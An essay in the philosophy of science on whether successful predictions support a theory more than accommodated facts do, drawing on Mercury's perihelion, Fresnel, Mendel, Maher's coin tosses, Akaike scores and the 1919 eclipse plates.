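In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it did not belong to the "problem-situation" that governed the hypothesis's construction. On this view, a known fact can support a theory if the theorist did not devise the theory to explain it. Critics complained that this makes the strength of the evidence depend on the theorist's aims. Worrall therefore asked whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory, whatever the theorist hoped to explain.

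This change of wording matters for Mercury. Einstein had hoped since 1907 that a new theory of gravitation would explain the drift, so it belonged to his problem-situation. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the drift from an earlier version of his theory and got only 18 arcseconds. Votsis notes that the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour cite two letters in which Einstein said he used Mercury's orbit in choosing between versions of his theory, so in this sense he did use the fact. Unlike Hall, though, he did not use the drift to set a number, because his final theory had no such number to set.

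Historians of optics face the same difficulty. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory accounts for the bright and dark bands that physicists already knew appeared at the edge of a straight-edged object's shadow. The American philosopher Ronald Giere holds that Fresnel used this pattern to build his theory, because he would not have considered any theory that got it wrong, while Worrall holds that Fresnel did not use it. By Giere's standard, Einstein used almost every success of Newton's theory, because he required his own theory to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and objects move slowly. The same standard implies that a careful theorist uses almost every relevant known fact.

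Alan Musgrave made a more general objection in 1974. Two scientists can reach the same theory by different routes, so use novelty can make the same evidence support one scientist's theory more strongly than the other's. Suppose a physicist who had never heard of Mercury's drift had reached Einstein's equations from Einstein's other requirements alone. The drift would fully support this physicist's theory but might give Einstein's less support, although the equations are the same.

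Votsis develops this into a contradiction by imagining two scientific communities that have no contact with each other. One builds a hypothesis from one set of observations and uses it to predict a second set. The other builds the same hypothesis from the second set and predicts the first. The sets are equally varied and accurate. The first community must say that only the second set supports the hypothesis, and the second community must say that only the first set does. Requiring that no scientist anywhere in the universe has used the fact would avoid the contradiction, but nobody could check this. The same problem arises for temporal novelty, because communities can discover the same facts in different orders.

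Votsis's argument is very damaging to strong predictivism but much less so to the weak version, which treats prediction only as a sign of some other merit. Each community may lack information the other has, and people with different information can reasonably rely on different signs.

### What the best rival predicts

Musgrave preferred to compare a theory with its most plausible rival, which he called its "touchstone" theory. On his view, a fact supports a theory if the theory implies it and the touchstone does not. General relativity implies Mercury's drift and Newton's theory does not, so the drift supports general relativity regardless of what Einstein had read or hoped.

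Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, objects to Musgrave's view on the grounds that two theories can explain the same fact. Newton's theory and general relativity explain the precession of the equinoxes equally well. On Musgrave's view, precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein's theory appeared, although neither Newton's theory nor the earth's motion had changed. Musgrave could instead compare each theory with the rival that existed when the theory was new. But then precession and the existence of Neptune would support Newton's theory and not Einstein's, although both theories explain them.

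Worrall concludes that Musgrave's test answers a different question, which is whether a fact gives us reason to prefer one theory to another. Precession does not help us choose between Newton and Einstein because it supports them equally.

Hall's law raises another problem for Musgrave. Its best rival in 1894 was Newton's law, which does not imply the drift. On Musgrave's test the drift therefore supported Hall's law, although Hall had chosen his exponent to produce it. And if Hall's law had been the most plausible alternative in 1915, the drift would not have supported general relativity. By then Hall's law was no longer plausible, because its exponent would also make the moon's orbit turn about 140 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's law implies, and Ernest Brown's 1903 calculations of the moon's motion had ruled this out. But if we need such evidence to decide which rival is the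 most plausible, we must already have some way of judging how well evidence supports a theory.

### Lakatos and the progress of a research programme

Imre Lakatos taught at the London School of Economics, as did Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his account of science as a radical revision of Popper's way of distinguishing science from non-science. In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), Lakatos held that the only relevant evidence is evidence that a theory anticipates. He quoted Leibniz's letter to Conring, which Popper had also read, as an early statement of this idea.

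Lakatos assessed research programmes rather than individual theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of principles. Supporters of a programme keep the hard core and change the assumptions around it, the "protective belt", when observations conflict with a theory in the series. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel, unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if observers confirm at least some of these predictions. Lakatos called a programme that fails these conditions "degenerating", and thought a progressive programme supersedes a degenerating one.

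Newton's programme did well with Uranus by this standard. Its supporters kept the law of gravitation, proposed another planet, and found it. They made the same kind of change for Mercury when they proposed Vulcan. This was theoretically progressive, because it predicted another planet, but not empirically progressive.

Zahar used similar ideas to distinguish three faults people may mean when they call a hypothesis ad hoc. It may have no new consequences, it may have new consequences that nobody has confirmed, or it may not fit the guiding ideas of its programme. The Vulcan hypothesis had only the second fault. Hall's exponent had the second and arguably the third, since nothing in the guiding ideas of Newton's programme suggests a figure like 2.00000016.

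Lakatos's test is a reasonable way to notice that a programme is in trouble. If its supporters must keep patching it after each surprise, we have reason to doubt the principles they are protecting, even though each patched version agrees with the facts. But Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, and he allowed that scientists may rationally stay with one in the hope that it will. The test is therefore more useful to a historian than to a scientist who has to decide what to work on.

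Lakatos's claim about evidence does not follow from his test of programmes. We can agree that a programme has stagnated because it predicts nothing new, and still think that known facts support its theories. Lakatos eventually relaxed the claim. In a paper on Copernicus that he wrote with Zahar, he adopted Zahar's definition of novelty, under which known facts can count as novel.

### Did the facts have a chance to refute the theory?

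None of the three definitions shows why a theory should get no support from a fact its author used. In the 1980s Giere argued that a good test must be likely to reject a false hypothesis, and that facts built into a hypothesis had "no chance of refuting the hypothesis even if it were wildly mistaken". If Fresnel would never have proposed a theory that gave the wrong pattern for straight edges, his theory was almost certain to agree with the pattern whether or not the theory was correct.

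Howson replied in 1990 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. An experiment could have produced a different result, but a particular result, such as "the pattern looked like this", either contradicts a given hypothesis or does not. How someone thought of the hypothesis does not make it safer from refutation.

Howson's counterexample is an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back, and repeats this 10,000 times. She gets 6,000 black tickets and concludes that the proportion of black tickets is within about 0.01 of 0.6. She has certainly used the data to construct her hypothesis. But statisticians would say that the data support it very well, because proportions in samples of this size seldom stray far from the true proportion. The standard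 error, which measures the typical size of the difference, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005.

The margin of 0.01 is about twice this, and a margin that wide includes the true proportion at least 95% of the time. If the true proportion were 0.62, for example, she would get 6,000 or fewer black tickets only about once in 50,000 attempts. The data support her conclusion just as well as they would if someone had guessed before the draws that the proportion was between 0.59 and 0.61.

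Mayo identifies where Giere's argument fails. Giere is right that a hypothesis designed to fit the data will fit "no matter what", if this means whatever the data turn out to be. It does not follow that the method will produce a hypothesis that fits whether or not the hypothesis is true. The person drawing tickets is certain to end up with a hypothesis that agrees with her sample, but she has at most a 5% chance of ending up with a false one.

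Mayo illustrates the difference with the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York in February 1993. Within a day there were nineteen telephone calls claiming responsibility, but people gave them little credence because they came after the first news reports. Within a week investigators had identified the man who rented the van that carried the bomb, from an identification number on a mangled piece of its chassis. The callers and the investigators both fitted their claims to facts they already had. But anyone could have telephoned, guilty or not, whereas the number would have been very unlikely to lead to this man's rental if someone else had rented the van. A defence lawyer could correctly object that the investigators had built their theory to account for the evidence, but this would not weaken the case against his client.

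Mayo's simplest example is the average score of the students in her logic class on the SAT, an American university entrance test. She adds the scores, divides by the number of students and gets 1121. The hypothesis that the average is 1121 comes entirely from the scores, and they are the best possible evidence for it.

Worrall answers that this is not really a hypothesis and that adding up the scores is not really a test. A test must have a possible outcome that would conflict with the hypothesis, and this calculation can't conflict with the figure it produces. He also finds it meaningless to ask for the probability that the figure would have passed if it were false, since it can't be false if the scores and the arithmetic are right.

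But we can avoid that question by noting that the method never gives a wrong answer. Votsis adds that someone might have guessed 1121 from experience of how logic students usually do. We would check the guess by adding up the scores, and agree that they fully supported it. He argues that if the scores support the figure when someone guesses it, they also support it when someone calculates it. Worrall may be right about the word "test", but the example still refutes the thesis that data never support a claim made from them.

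### Worrall's two kinds of support

The urn and the class average are unusual examples because nobody doubts the assumptions behind them. The person drawing tickets assumes that the urn's contents do not change between draws, and her 6,000 black tickets are no evidence for this. In most scientific cases, a theorist uses data to complete a general theory that may itself be false. Worrall therefore separates support for a specific version of a theory from support for the general theory.

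One of his examples is the wavelength of sodium light, the yellow light of older street lamps. The wave theory of light implies that this light has some wavelength, but leaves the figure as a free parameter. To find it, a physicist shines the light through two narrow slits a distance d apart onto a screen at a distance D, and measures the distance X from the central bright band to the next one. The theory implies that the wavelength is

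λ = dX / √(X² + D²).

Suppose the slits are 0.25 millimetres apart, the screen is 1,000 millimetres away, and the next bright band is 2.36 millimetres from the centre. The wavelength is then about 0.00059 millimetres. Anyone who accepts the wave theory must accept this figure, within the error of measurement. But the result gives a doubter no new reason to believe that light consists of waves, because the physicist would have calculated some wavelength whatever the distance between the bands.

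We can express this in probabilities. Let T be the general theory, T′ the specific version, and E the measurement. T′ includes everything in T, and T together with E implies T′. Once we know E, T and T′ must therefore stand or fall together:

P(T′ | E) = P(T | E).

Suppose a physicist is 90% confident in the wave theory and considers a hundred wavelengths equally likely. Measuring the wavelength raises the probability of the version with that wavelength from 0.9% to 90%, while the wave theory stays at 90%. If the physicist had given the wave theory a probability of 1%, the specific version couldn't rise above 1%. Worrall concludes that a fact used to set a free parameter gives us reason to accept the specific version only to the extent that we have independent reason to accept the general theory. This agrees with Howson's calculation about an adjustable number, in which the fitted version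 and the general theory both ended with a probability of about 5%.

Worrall applies the same reasoning to a defence of creationism. In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Gosse suggested that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them. If someone is certain that God created the world in 4004 BC, much as it is now, the fossils give them an excellent reason to accept Gosse's version of creationism. But the fossils give no one else a reason to accept creationism. The wavelength case differs in that physicists had other evidence for the wave theory.

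Worrall thinks that a general theory can get such evidence in two ways. One is for the completed version to predict something that nobody used to complete it. For example, if sodium light has a wavelength of 0.00059 millimetres, the wave theory implies that a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide will produce its first dark band about 5.9 millimetres from the centre of a screen 1,000 millimetres away. No adjustable number is left, so the prediction could fail. If it succeeds, it supports the wave theory as well as the wavelength given for sodium light. Similarly, the discovery of Neptune supported Newton's theory itself, not just the version with an extra planet.

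The other way is for a fact to follow naturally from the theory's basic idea, even if everyone already knew it. Mars usually moves eastward against the stars, but about every 780 days it slows down, stops, and moves westward for a while. The basic idea of Ptolemy's astronomy, that the planets circle the earth, does not lead us to expect this. Ptolemy explained it by putting Mars on an epicycle and choosing the sizes and speeds of the circles to match the observations. Worrall holds that the backward motion supports this arrangement for someone who already believes that the planets circle the earth, but gives no further reason to believe that they do.

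In Copernicus's astronomy, the earth and Mars both circle the sun, and the earth moves faster on a smaller orbit. Whenever the earth overtakes Mars, Mars appears to move backward, as a slower car seems to when we pass it. The theory even connects the periods. The earth takes about 365 days to go round and Mars about 687, so the earth should overtake Mars every

1 / (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days.

Ptolemy's model gives the same figure, but only because he set the epicycle's speed to match the sun's motion. Worrall therefore counts backward motion as strong support for Copernicus, although astronomers had known about it for centuries. He limits this claim to the general pattern, because Copernicus also needed epicycles to get the details right.

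Mercury's drift seems to belong with the backward motion of Mars, because general relativity implies it without any number that Einstein could adjust. Einstein did use Mercury in rejecting an earlier version of the theory, but this doesn't matter on Worrall's account, which depends on what the theory leaves open, not on what the theorist was thinking.

### How far the settlement works

Votsis complains that Worrall says very little about what makes a consequence natural. Copernicus's basic idea does not strictly imply that Mars will appear to move backward. As Worrall himself points out, Mars could be on an epicycle that moves only when the earth is overtaking it, and in just the way needed to hide the backward motion. This assumption is bizarre, but Worrall relies on our judgement to recognise that. We can often make such judgements confidently, though we have no general rule for them.

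Votsis also thinks that Worrall has not escaped the objection about two routes to one theory. One physicist can use the two-slit experiment to find the wavelength and then predict the single-slit result, while another does the reverse. They reach the same theory from the same data, but on Worrall's account they disagree about which experiment supports the wave theory in general. Worrall replies that the difference is unimportant, because each has used one result to set the wavelength and correctly predicted the other.

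Worrall's reply is sound if we ask how strongly the two results *together* support the wave theory. Suppose that each experiment has ten equally likely results if the theory is false, and that the theory allows ten equally likely wavelengths, each of which fixes both results. If the theory is false, any given pair of results has a probability of 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. If it is true, each pair that matches one of the wavelengths has a probability of 1/10. A matching pair is therefore ten times as likely if the theory is true, whichever experiment came first. Votsis is right that Worrall's account gives conflicting answers about each result separately, so it is better to assess the support from the pair.

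Worrall objects that Mayo's account doesn't work for the sodium measurement. Her definition requires that the hypothesis would probably have fitted the data less well if it were false. But if light did not consist of waves, the wavelength calculated from the two-slit pattern would still have agreed with that pattern. Mayo could answer that the measurement severely tests a more limited claim: if sodium light has a wavelength, it is close to 0.00059 millimetres. That answer is very close to Worrall's idea of support that depends on accepting the general theory. Iseda (2022), in *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, also accepts that evidence used to build a hypothesis can sometimes test it severely, but denies that Mayo's definition matches our intuitions about good tests better than use novelty does.

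Worrall goes too far when he says that a fact used to set a parameter gives no support to the general theory. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014), in *Introduction*, describe a correction that Schurz proposed: such a fact gives no support only if the theory could have fitted every possible result. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results, all equally likely if the theory is false. If the theory has an adjustable number that lets it match any of the ten, and it also makes them all equally likely, the result that occurs doesn't support it. But if the theory can match only two of them, and makes those two equally likely, each has a probability of 50% if the theory is true and 10% if it is false. If the theory starts with a probability of 10%, either of those results raises it to about 36%, even if the theorist then uses that result to set the number.

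The two-slit experiment fits this description. The wave theory allows almost any distance between the bright bands, so we can use the distance only to find the wavelength. But the theory does imply that there will be bright and dark bands, and that the bright ones will be almost evenly spaced near the centre. The physicist who measured the bands to find the wavelength could have seen two plain patches of light instead, so her observation also gave her some reason to believe that light consists of waves.

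## Why a successful prediction may indicate a better theory

Even if facts used to build a theory can support it, a successful prediction may indicate that the theory has some further merit. Since the 1980s, philosophers have proposed several candidates for this merit. For each candidate, there are conditions under which we learn nothing new from knowing that a theory predicted a fact.

### Foretelling a hundred coin tosses

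Maher asks us to imagine two people and a coin that looks normal. The first person watches 99 tosses, which follow no apparent pattern, then reports those results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. The second person predicts all 100 results before the coin is tossed, also ending with heads, and her first 99 predictions are correct. The people Maher consulted thought the man had about an even chance of being right about the last toss and the woman was almost certain to be right.

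They reasoned that the woman can't just be guessing. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is

(1/2)⁹⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

Even if only one forecaster in a billion has a reliable method, having one is still about 6 × 10²⁰ times as likely as guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck, so the woman almost certainly has one. After just 30 correct forecasts, a reliable method would be about as likely as luck, since the chance of guessing 30 tosses correctly is also roughly one in a billion. The man's performance is no evidence of a method, because anyone can read back results from a notebook.

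One formula covers both people. Let r be the probability, after the 99 tosses, that the person has a completely reliable method, and let d be the probability that the last forecast is right if the person is only guessing. The probability that the person is right about all 100 tosses is then

r + (1 − r)d.

For a patternless series, d is 1/2. The man's r is close to 0, so the formula gives about 1/2. The woman's r is close to 1, so it gives nearly 1. The order of events matters only because it affects r.

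Maher proved a general version of this result for scientific hypotheses. He first treated every method as either completely reliable or no better than chance, and later allowed for degrees of reliability. He also listed the assumptions he needed, which show when prediction has no advantage. If we already know how reliable a method is, for example, a success can't teach us anything about its reliability. Prediction can even count against a hypothesis. Suppose an experimenter secretly tosses the coin 100 times. If the last toss was heads, he shows someone the first 99 results and asks for a forecast of the last. If it was tails, he asks someone to predict all 100. Anyone who knows this and hears a prediction of all 100 tosses that ends in heads should expect it to be wrong. Maher thinks such cases are rare in science.

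He concluded that Popper and many others were wrong to hold that how someone found a hypothesis doesn't affect how well the evidence supports it. If we have reason to think a method is reliable, we also have reason to believe the hypotheses it generates.

Barnes objects that we should ask how many people were making forecasts. If enough people had tried, the successful forecaster would look like the winner of a lottery. If a thousand people each guess ten tosses, about one should get them all right. But if everyone on earth guessed 99 tosses, the chance that anybody would get them all right is about 1 in 10²⁰. The objection therefore barely weakens Maher's example, but it is serious for scientific predictions, which are seldom as improbable as 99 correct guesses and often come from fields in which many people are trying.

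### Lists with and without a pattern

In 2001, the philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people forecast that the alternation will continue. It then hardly matters who wrote the list first, because we trust the man's forecast about as much as the woman's.

Maher's formula gives the same result. After 99 alternating tosses, we have overwhelming evidence that something is making the coin alternate, so even someone with no special method can predict the next toss. The probability d is then close to 1, so the value of r makes almost no difference. The woman's success still shows that she knew something in advance, but we no longer need her knowledge to predict the 100th toss.

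Lange explained the difference with an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An arbitrary conjunction is a statement whose parts have nothing to do with one another, such as "the sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number", so evidence for one part is no evidence for the other. A patternless list of tosses looks like an arbitrary conjunction, so 99 correct entries give us no reason to trust the last one. But if somebody wrote the list in advance, we suspect that something we haven't noticed connects its entries. With the alternating list, we can see the connection.

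According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange thinks that theorists who accommodate known facts tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. His example is Lorentz, who added the contraction of moving bodies to his theory of electricity and magnetism. Evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of the theory, nor did evidence for the rest support the contraction. Lange thinks this is essentially why Einstein rejected the addition as ad hoc.

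Lange's idea also helps with Howson's puzzle about the bizarre curve, which seems much better supported if someone drew it before the data came in. A very irregular curve resembles a patternless list. If the points had fallen along a straight line, few people would care whether someone had drawn the line first. Howson's example is persuasive partly because we can see no connection between one stretch of his curve and the next.

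Dellsén points out that Lange's argument is limited, because if we already know that a hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, learning that it predicted the data can't show that it is unified. Worrall rejects the argument altogether. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), he maintains that his own account, on which a fact used to complete a theory supports that theory only conditionally, handles both Lange's examples and Maher's.

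### Adjustments the theorist does not notice

Peter Lipton offered a more psychological explanation. A theorist who has to account for an awkward fact may force the theory to agree with it by adding an assumption that fits poorly with the rest. Lipton called this fudging. A theorist who doesn't yet know a fact cannot fudge the theory to fit it.

One could object that we should simply look for the forced assumption. If we find one, we can count it against the theory, and if we don't, we have no reason to hold the accommodation against the theory. Chemists could see what was wrong with the suggestion that phlogiston has negative weight without knowing the suggestion's history.

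Lipton replied that scientists are imperfect judges of how well the parts of a theory fit together, especially when the theory is their own. A theorist may sincerely think that an adjustment is natural when it isn't, so the theory may have less support than the theorist believes. Colleagues who learn that the theorist adjusted the theory to fit the data have a reason to suspect this, even if they can't identify the fault. The argument is therefore strongest for complicated theories, in which a forced assumption is easy to miss, and has little force against very simple ones.

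### Fitting the errors along with the pattern

We can measure a similar fault in curve fitting. Measurements contain errors, or "noise", so even the correct curve seldom passes through every data point. Someone who draws a curve through all the points has probably fitted the errors as well as the underlying pattern, which is called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the theorist fails to guard against overfitting.

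Suppose we measure some quantity on six successive days and get 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 3.9, 5.1 and 5.8. The best straight line misses each figure by less than 0.2 and gives about 6.9 for the seventh day. A polynomial with six adjustable coefficients passes exactly through all six points but gives −1.4 for the seventh day. Most people would trust the line, although it fits the data less well.

In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a close fit. His score for a model is

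log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term, the log-likelihood, is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Given certain assumptions, the score is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data of the same kind. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Log-likelihood | Adjustable parameters | Score |
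|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −20 | 2 | −22 |
| Complicated | −17.5 | 6 | −23.5 |

The complicated model makes the data about 12 times (e²·⁵) as probable as the simple one does. But to make up for its four extra parameters, it would have to make the data about 55 times (e⁴) as probable. So we should expect the simple model to predict better.

Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory using only the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. If both propose the same theory, the order in which they worked makes no difference. Nor does it matter if we know both models and can calculate their scores. Annie's method may even be better, since she used more data to set her parameters. The order matters only when we don't know what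 the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them. In that case, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

Douglas and Magnus think that prediction remains useful even when we can calculate the score. We can't use Akaike's formula to check that the assumptions behind it hold, and we also have to decide which parameters count as adjustable. Someone could take the complicated model in the table, fix five of its six coefficients at their best-fitting values, and present the result as a model with one adjustable parameter. Its score would be −17.5 − 1 = −18.5, higher than the simple model's. To reject this trick, we have to judge whether the theorist had independent reasons for the five values. Malcolm Forster and Sober, who raised the problem, have proposed a solution, but a successful prediction is a more direct check.

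There are also doubts about whether the lesson applies more widely. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that a scientific theory's general commitments, such as which body is at the centre of the planetary system, can be treated like a model with adjustable details. But Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no universal principle favours simple hypotheses, and that when simplicity does help, it stands in for particular background facts. There is also no agreed way to count the adjustable parts of Newtonian mechanics, whereas it is fairly clear how many coefficients a polynomial has.

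Even for curves and similar models, a perfect fit is not always a fault. In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland discussed a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that learned to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. He observed that a network with too much internal structure can in effect memorise its examples and then fail on new ones. But *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses more recent machine learning research, which found that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict new cases well. If we can't always tell from a model's size or fit whether it will predict well, we have more reason to test it on data that nobody used to build it.

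### What success reveals about the theorist

Many predictivists argue, as in the no-miracles argument, that a theory's origin explains why it fits the facts used to build it, and that only its truth can explain why it fits other facts. But whether a theory implies a fact is a matter of logic, like whether 17 is prime, so the theory's origin cannot explain it. The two explanations are also compatible, as Dellsén notes, because a theory designed to fit the facts can also be true.

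In 2003 the philosopher Roger White offered a better argument than this one. He asked why the *theorist* chose a theory that implies the fact. She may have designed it to do so, or her choice may have been "reliably aimed at the truth", meaning that her method gave her a good chance of finding a true theory. White compared theorists to archers, who differ in how reliably they aim.

Suppose half the theorists in a field aim well. Without knowing the result of a certain experiment, those who aim well choose a theory that implies it 80% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time. If a theorist's theory correctly predicts the result, the probability that she aims well rises from 50% to about 89%. But if she already knew the result and designed her theory to imply it, the theory would have implied it whether or not she aimed well, so the probability stays at 50%.

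White regarded this as a defence of strong predictivism. He argued that prediction would still have some advantage for scientists who knew the theory and all the available evidence, because they would not be certain how reliable their instruments and ways of weighing evidence were. Each successful prediction would give them more reason to trust these. This is a good point about real scientists, but it makes prediction valuable as a sign of reliability. If we could find out directly how reliable the instruments and methods were, prediction would add nothing, as in Maher's case. White's view therefore seems closer to weak predictivism than he allowed.

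Barnes focuses on why scientists endorse theories rather than how they build them. Someone might think of a theory in a dream, but Barnes cares about the evidence on which a scientist publicly endorses it. On his definition, a fact is a novel success for a theory if the scientist gave the theory a high probability without relying on observations of that fact. This makes prediction a matter of degree, because a scientist who endorses a theory more strongly also predicts its consequences more strongly.

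Suppose a pharmacologist announces, before any trial, that a new drug will lower blood pressure in adults. An outsider who respects her can infer that she has some reason, perhaps a belief about how an enzyme narrows the arteries, without knowing what it is. If the first trial succeeds, it supports her reason as well as her claim, and the better-supported reason then further supports the claim. A colleague who backs the drug only because of the trial has not shown that he has any such reason. Keynes had already remarked that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have grounds for it, and Barnes adds that success is evidence for those grounds.

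Clark Glymour, who reviewed Barnes's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, was not convinced by the first step. Rational scientists can start with different degrees of belief, so the pharmacologist may back the drug only because she was already more inclined to believe in it. The historical record also gives us little reason to trust scientists' endorsements, since many rested on what now looks like insufficient evidence. Glymour found Barnes's argument about what happens after a success much more convincing. That makes sense, because it is easy to endorse a drug before its trial, but correctly predicting an unlikely result is some evidence that the forecaster had good reasons.

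### When the theory is open to inspection

Syrjänen rejects both main strategies for defending prediction. The strategy he calls negative is to point out the dangers of accommodation, such as fudging and overfitting. The one he calls positive is to argue that only the truth of a theory, or the reliability of the method behind it, can explain its novel successes.

He argues against the negative strategy that the favourite examples leave out what scientists normally publish. The client of the two financial advisers sees neither theory, and the adviser who claims to explain past prices may be lying. But scientists have to present their theories and evidence so that others can examine them.

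Syrjänen illustrates this with an imaginary theory that a certain geological event makes an earthquake more likely. One scientist derives the theory from well-established geology, predicts that such events will tend to go with earthquakes, then finds this pattern in long-term worldwide records. Another starts with the records, frames the theory to fit them, and afterwards finds support for it in the same geology. Because the theory is simple and everyone can see the evidence, Syrjänen finds no reason to trust one scientist's version more than the other's.

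He is right if we know everything relevant, but that includes how many kinds of event the second scientist tried before he found one that correlated with earthquakes. The geology makes a long search less worrying because it gives us an independent reason to expect the connection.

Syrjänen grants that prediction can have a modest advantage, but says that more accommodated evidence can often outweigh it. This seems fair when the concern is overfitting. A curve fitted carefully to a thousand points is usually a better guide than one fitted to ten points and then used to predict three more.

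Syrjänen argues against the positive strategy by developing an idea of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who compared science to natural selection. Scientists propose many theories and drop those that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones have been successful. Syrjänen argues that this applies to novel predictions too, because many people compete to make them over long periods. His argument weakens the inference from one impressive success to the truth of a theory, much as Barnes's crowd of forecasters does. It is less effective when an already selected theory keeps passing new tests, because a theory that had survived by luck should start to fail. Syrjänen would judge theories by what they imply instead of by novelty, including how precise their consequences are and how wide a range of facts they cover.

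Other critics think that prediction matters only as a sign of a theory's power to explain and unify. Douglas and Magnus answer that people often disagree about what explains what. Quantum mechanics made successful predictions from the start, and people now regard it as explanatory partly because its success changed their view of what counts as an explanation. If scientists had waited for everyone to agree that it was explanatory, they would have taken much longer to take it seriously. The philosopher David Harker asks why we should look to predictions rather than other signs, such as an expert's support. Douglas and Magnus reply that we can't separate the two, because making successful predictions is part of what makes someone an expert. They conclude that prediction is a sign of several merits at once, and that no other single sign could replace it.

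### The honesty of the data

All these arguments assume the data are genuine, but Dellsén's case for accommodation depends on the possibility that someone faked them. A 2009 analysis combining several surveys found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

Dellsén's examples include the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, who fabricated semiconductor results that agreed with accepted theory. People discovered the fraud in 2002 because he had used identical noise in data from supposedly different experiments. Scientists can also deceive themselves. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he said made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effect, but N-rays do not exist. In both cases, the scientists had a result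 in mind before they reported their observations.

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is a more doubtful case. His theory implied that yellow peas should outnumber green ones by three to one in the second generation, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher examined Mendel's results in 1936 and concluded that someone had falsified most of them to match the theory, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel. If Mendel had counted the peas first and then devised a theory to fit the counts, there would have been no reason to suspect anyone of falsifying them.

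Dellsén uses a rule for uncertain evidence from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to show how doubts about data affect a hypothesis. The probability of the hypothesis should be an average of its probability if the data are accurate and its probability if they are not, weighted by how likely each of these is. Suppose a hypothesis would be 80% probable if the data were accurate and 20% probable if not. If we are 98% sure of the data, its probability is

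0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 79%.

If we are only 90% sure, it is 74%. All else being equal, accommodated data support the hypothesis more strongly than predicted data when we have more reason to suspect the predicted data.

A theorist who accommodates data can honestly alter the hypothesis to fit them, but Lipton worries about that freedom. Someone who revises an old theory to fit the latest results may also have wanted to save the theory all along, and could have distorted the results to make that easier.

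If Maher has correctly identified the advantage of prediction, Dellsén's argument leaves four possibilities:

| | We are sure the data are accurate | We are not sure the data are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| We know how reliable the theorist's method is | The order makes no difference | Accommodation counts for more |
| We don't know how reliable the method is | Prediction counts for more | It depends on the case |

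Dellsén believes that most scientific cases belong in the bottom right-hand corner, where we have no general way to tell which advantage is greater. We can still make reasonable judgements about particular cases. If an astronomer predicts the position of a new planet, any observatory can check it, so there is little point in faking the observation, and the main question is how the astronomer knew where to look. Fraud is much easier to get away with in a ten-year study that nobody is likely to repeat, and a scientist who had staked a reputation on the result in advance would have more reason to commit it.

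## What scientists did: light bending, the periodic table and the bright spot

The historian Stephen Brush studied whether scientists give predictions extra weight, while philosophers have mostly argued about whether they should. From the late 1980s he searched the papers, reviews and textbooks in which scientists gave their reasons for accepting a theory, looking for anyone who valued a result more because the theory had predicted it. His two best-known cases are the bending of starlight and the periodic table. John Worrall asked the same question about a bright spot in a shadow that helped make the wave theory of light famous.

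### The eclipse plates

General relativity implies that light grazing the sun bends by an angle, in radians, of

4GM / (c²R),

where R is the sun's radius. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. In 1911, working from an incomplete version of the theory, Einstein had predicted half as much. One gets the same half-sized figure from Newton's theory by treating light as a stream of fast particles.

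To measure the bending, astronomers had to photograph stars close to the sun during a total eclipse and compare the stars' positions with those in photographs taken when the sun was elsewhere. As Physics Today recounts, bad weather and the First World War defeated several attempts before 1919. The delay was perhaps lucky for Einstein, because he had meanwhile doubled his prediction. If an expedition had succeeded in 1914, astronomers would have known the correct figure before he finished his theory, and the bending would not have been a prediction by the test of dates.

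Two British parties of astronomers observed the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham went to Príncipe, an island off West Africa, and Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in Brazil. Each party took an astrographic telescope, designed for mapping the sky, and the Sobral party also had a smaller telescope with a 4-inch lens.

| Telescope | Plates measured | Bending at the sun's edge (arcseconds) |
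|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 18, all blurred | About 0.9 |

The margins are "probable errors", which have an even chance of including the true value and are about two-thirds the size of a standard error. The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard errors from Einstein's figure and more than six from the half-sized one. The Príncipe result is less than two standard errors from the half-sized figure, so it could not have settled much alone. The blurred Sobral plates agreed with the half-sized figure. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, had organised the expeditions. He and his colleagues set those plates aside and announced in November 1919 that Einstein was right.

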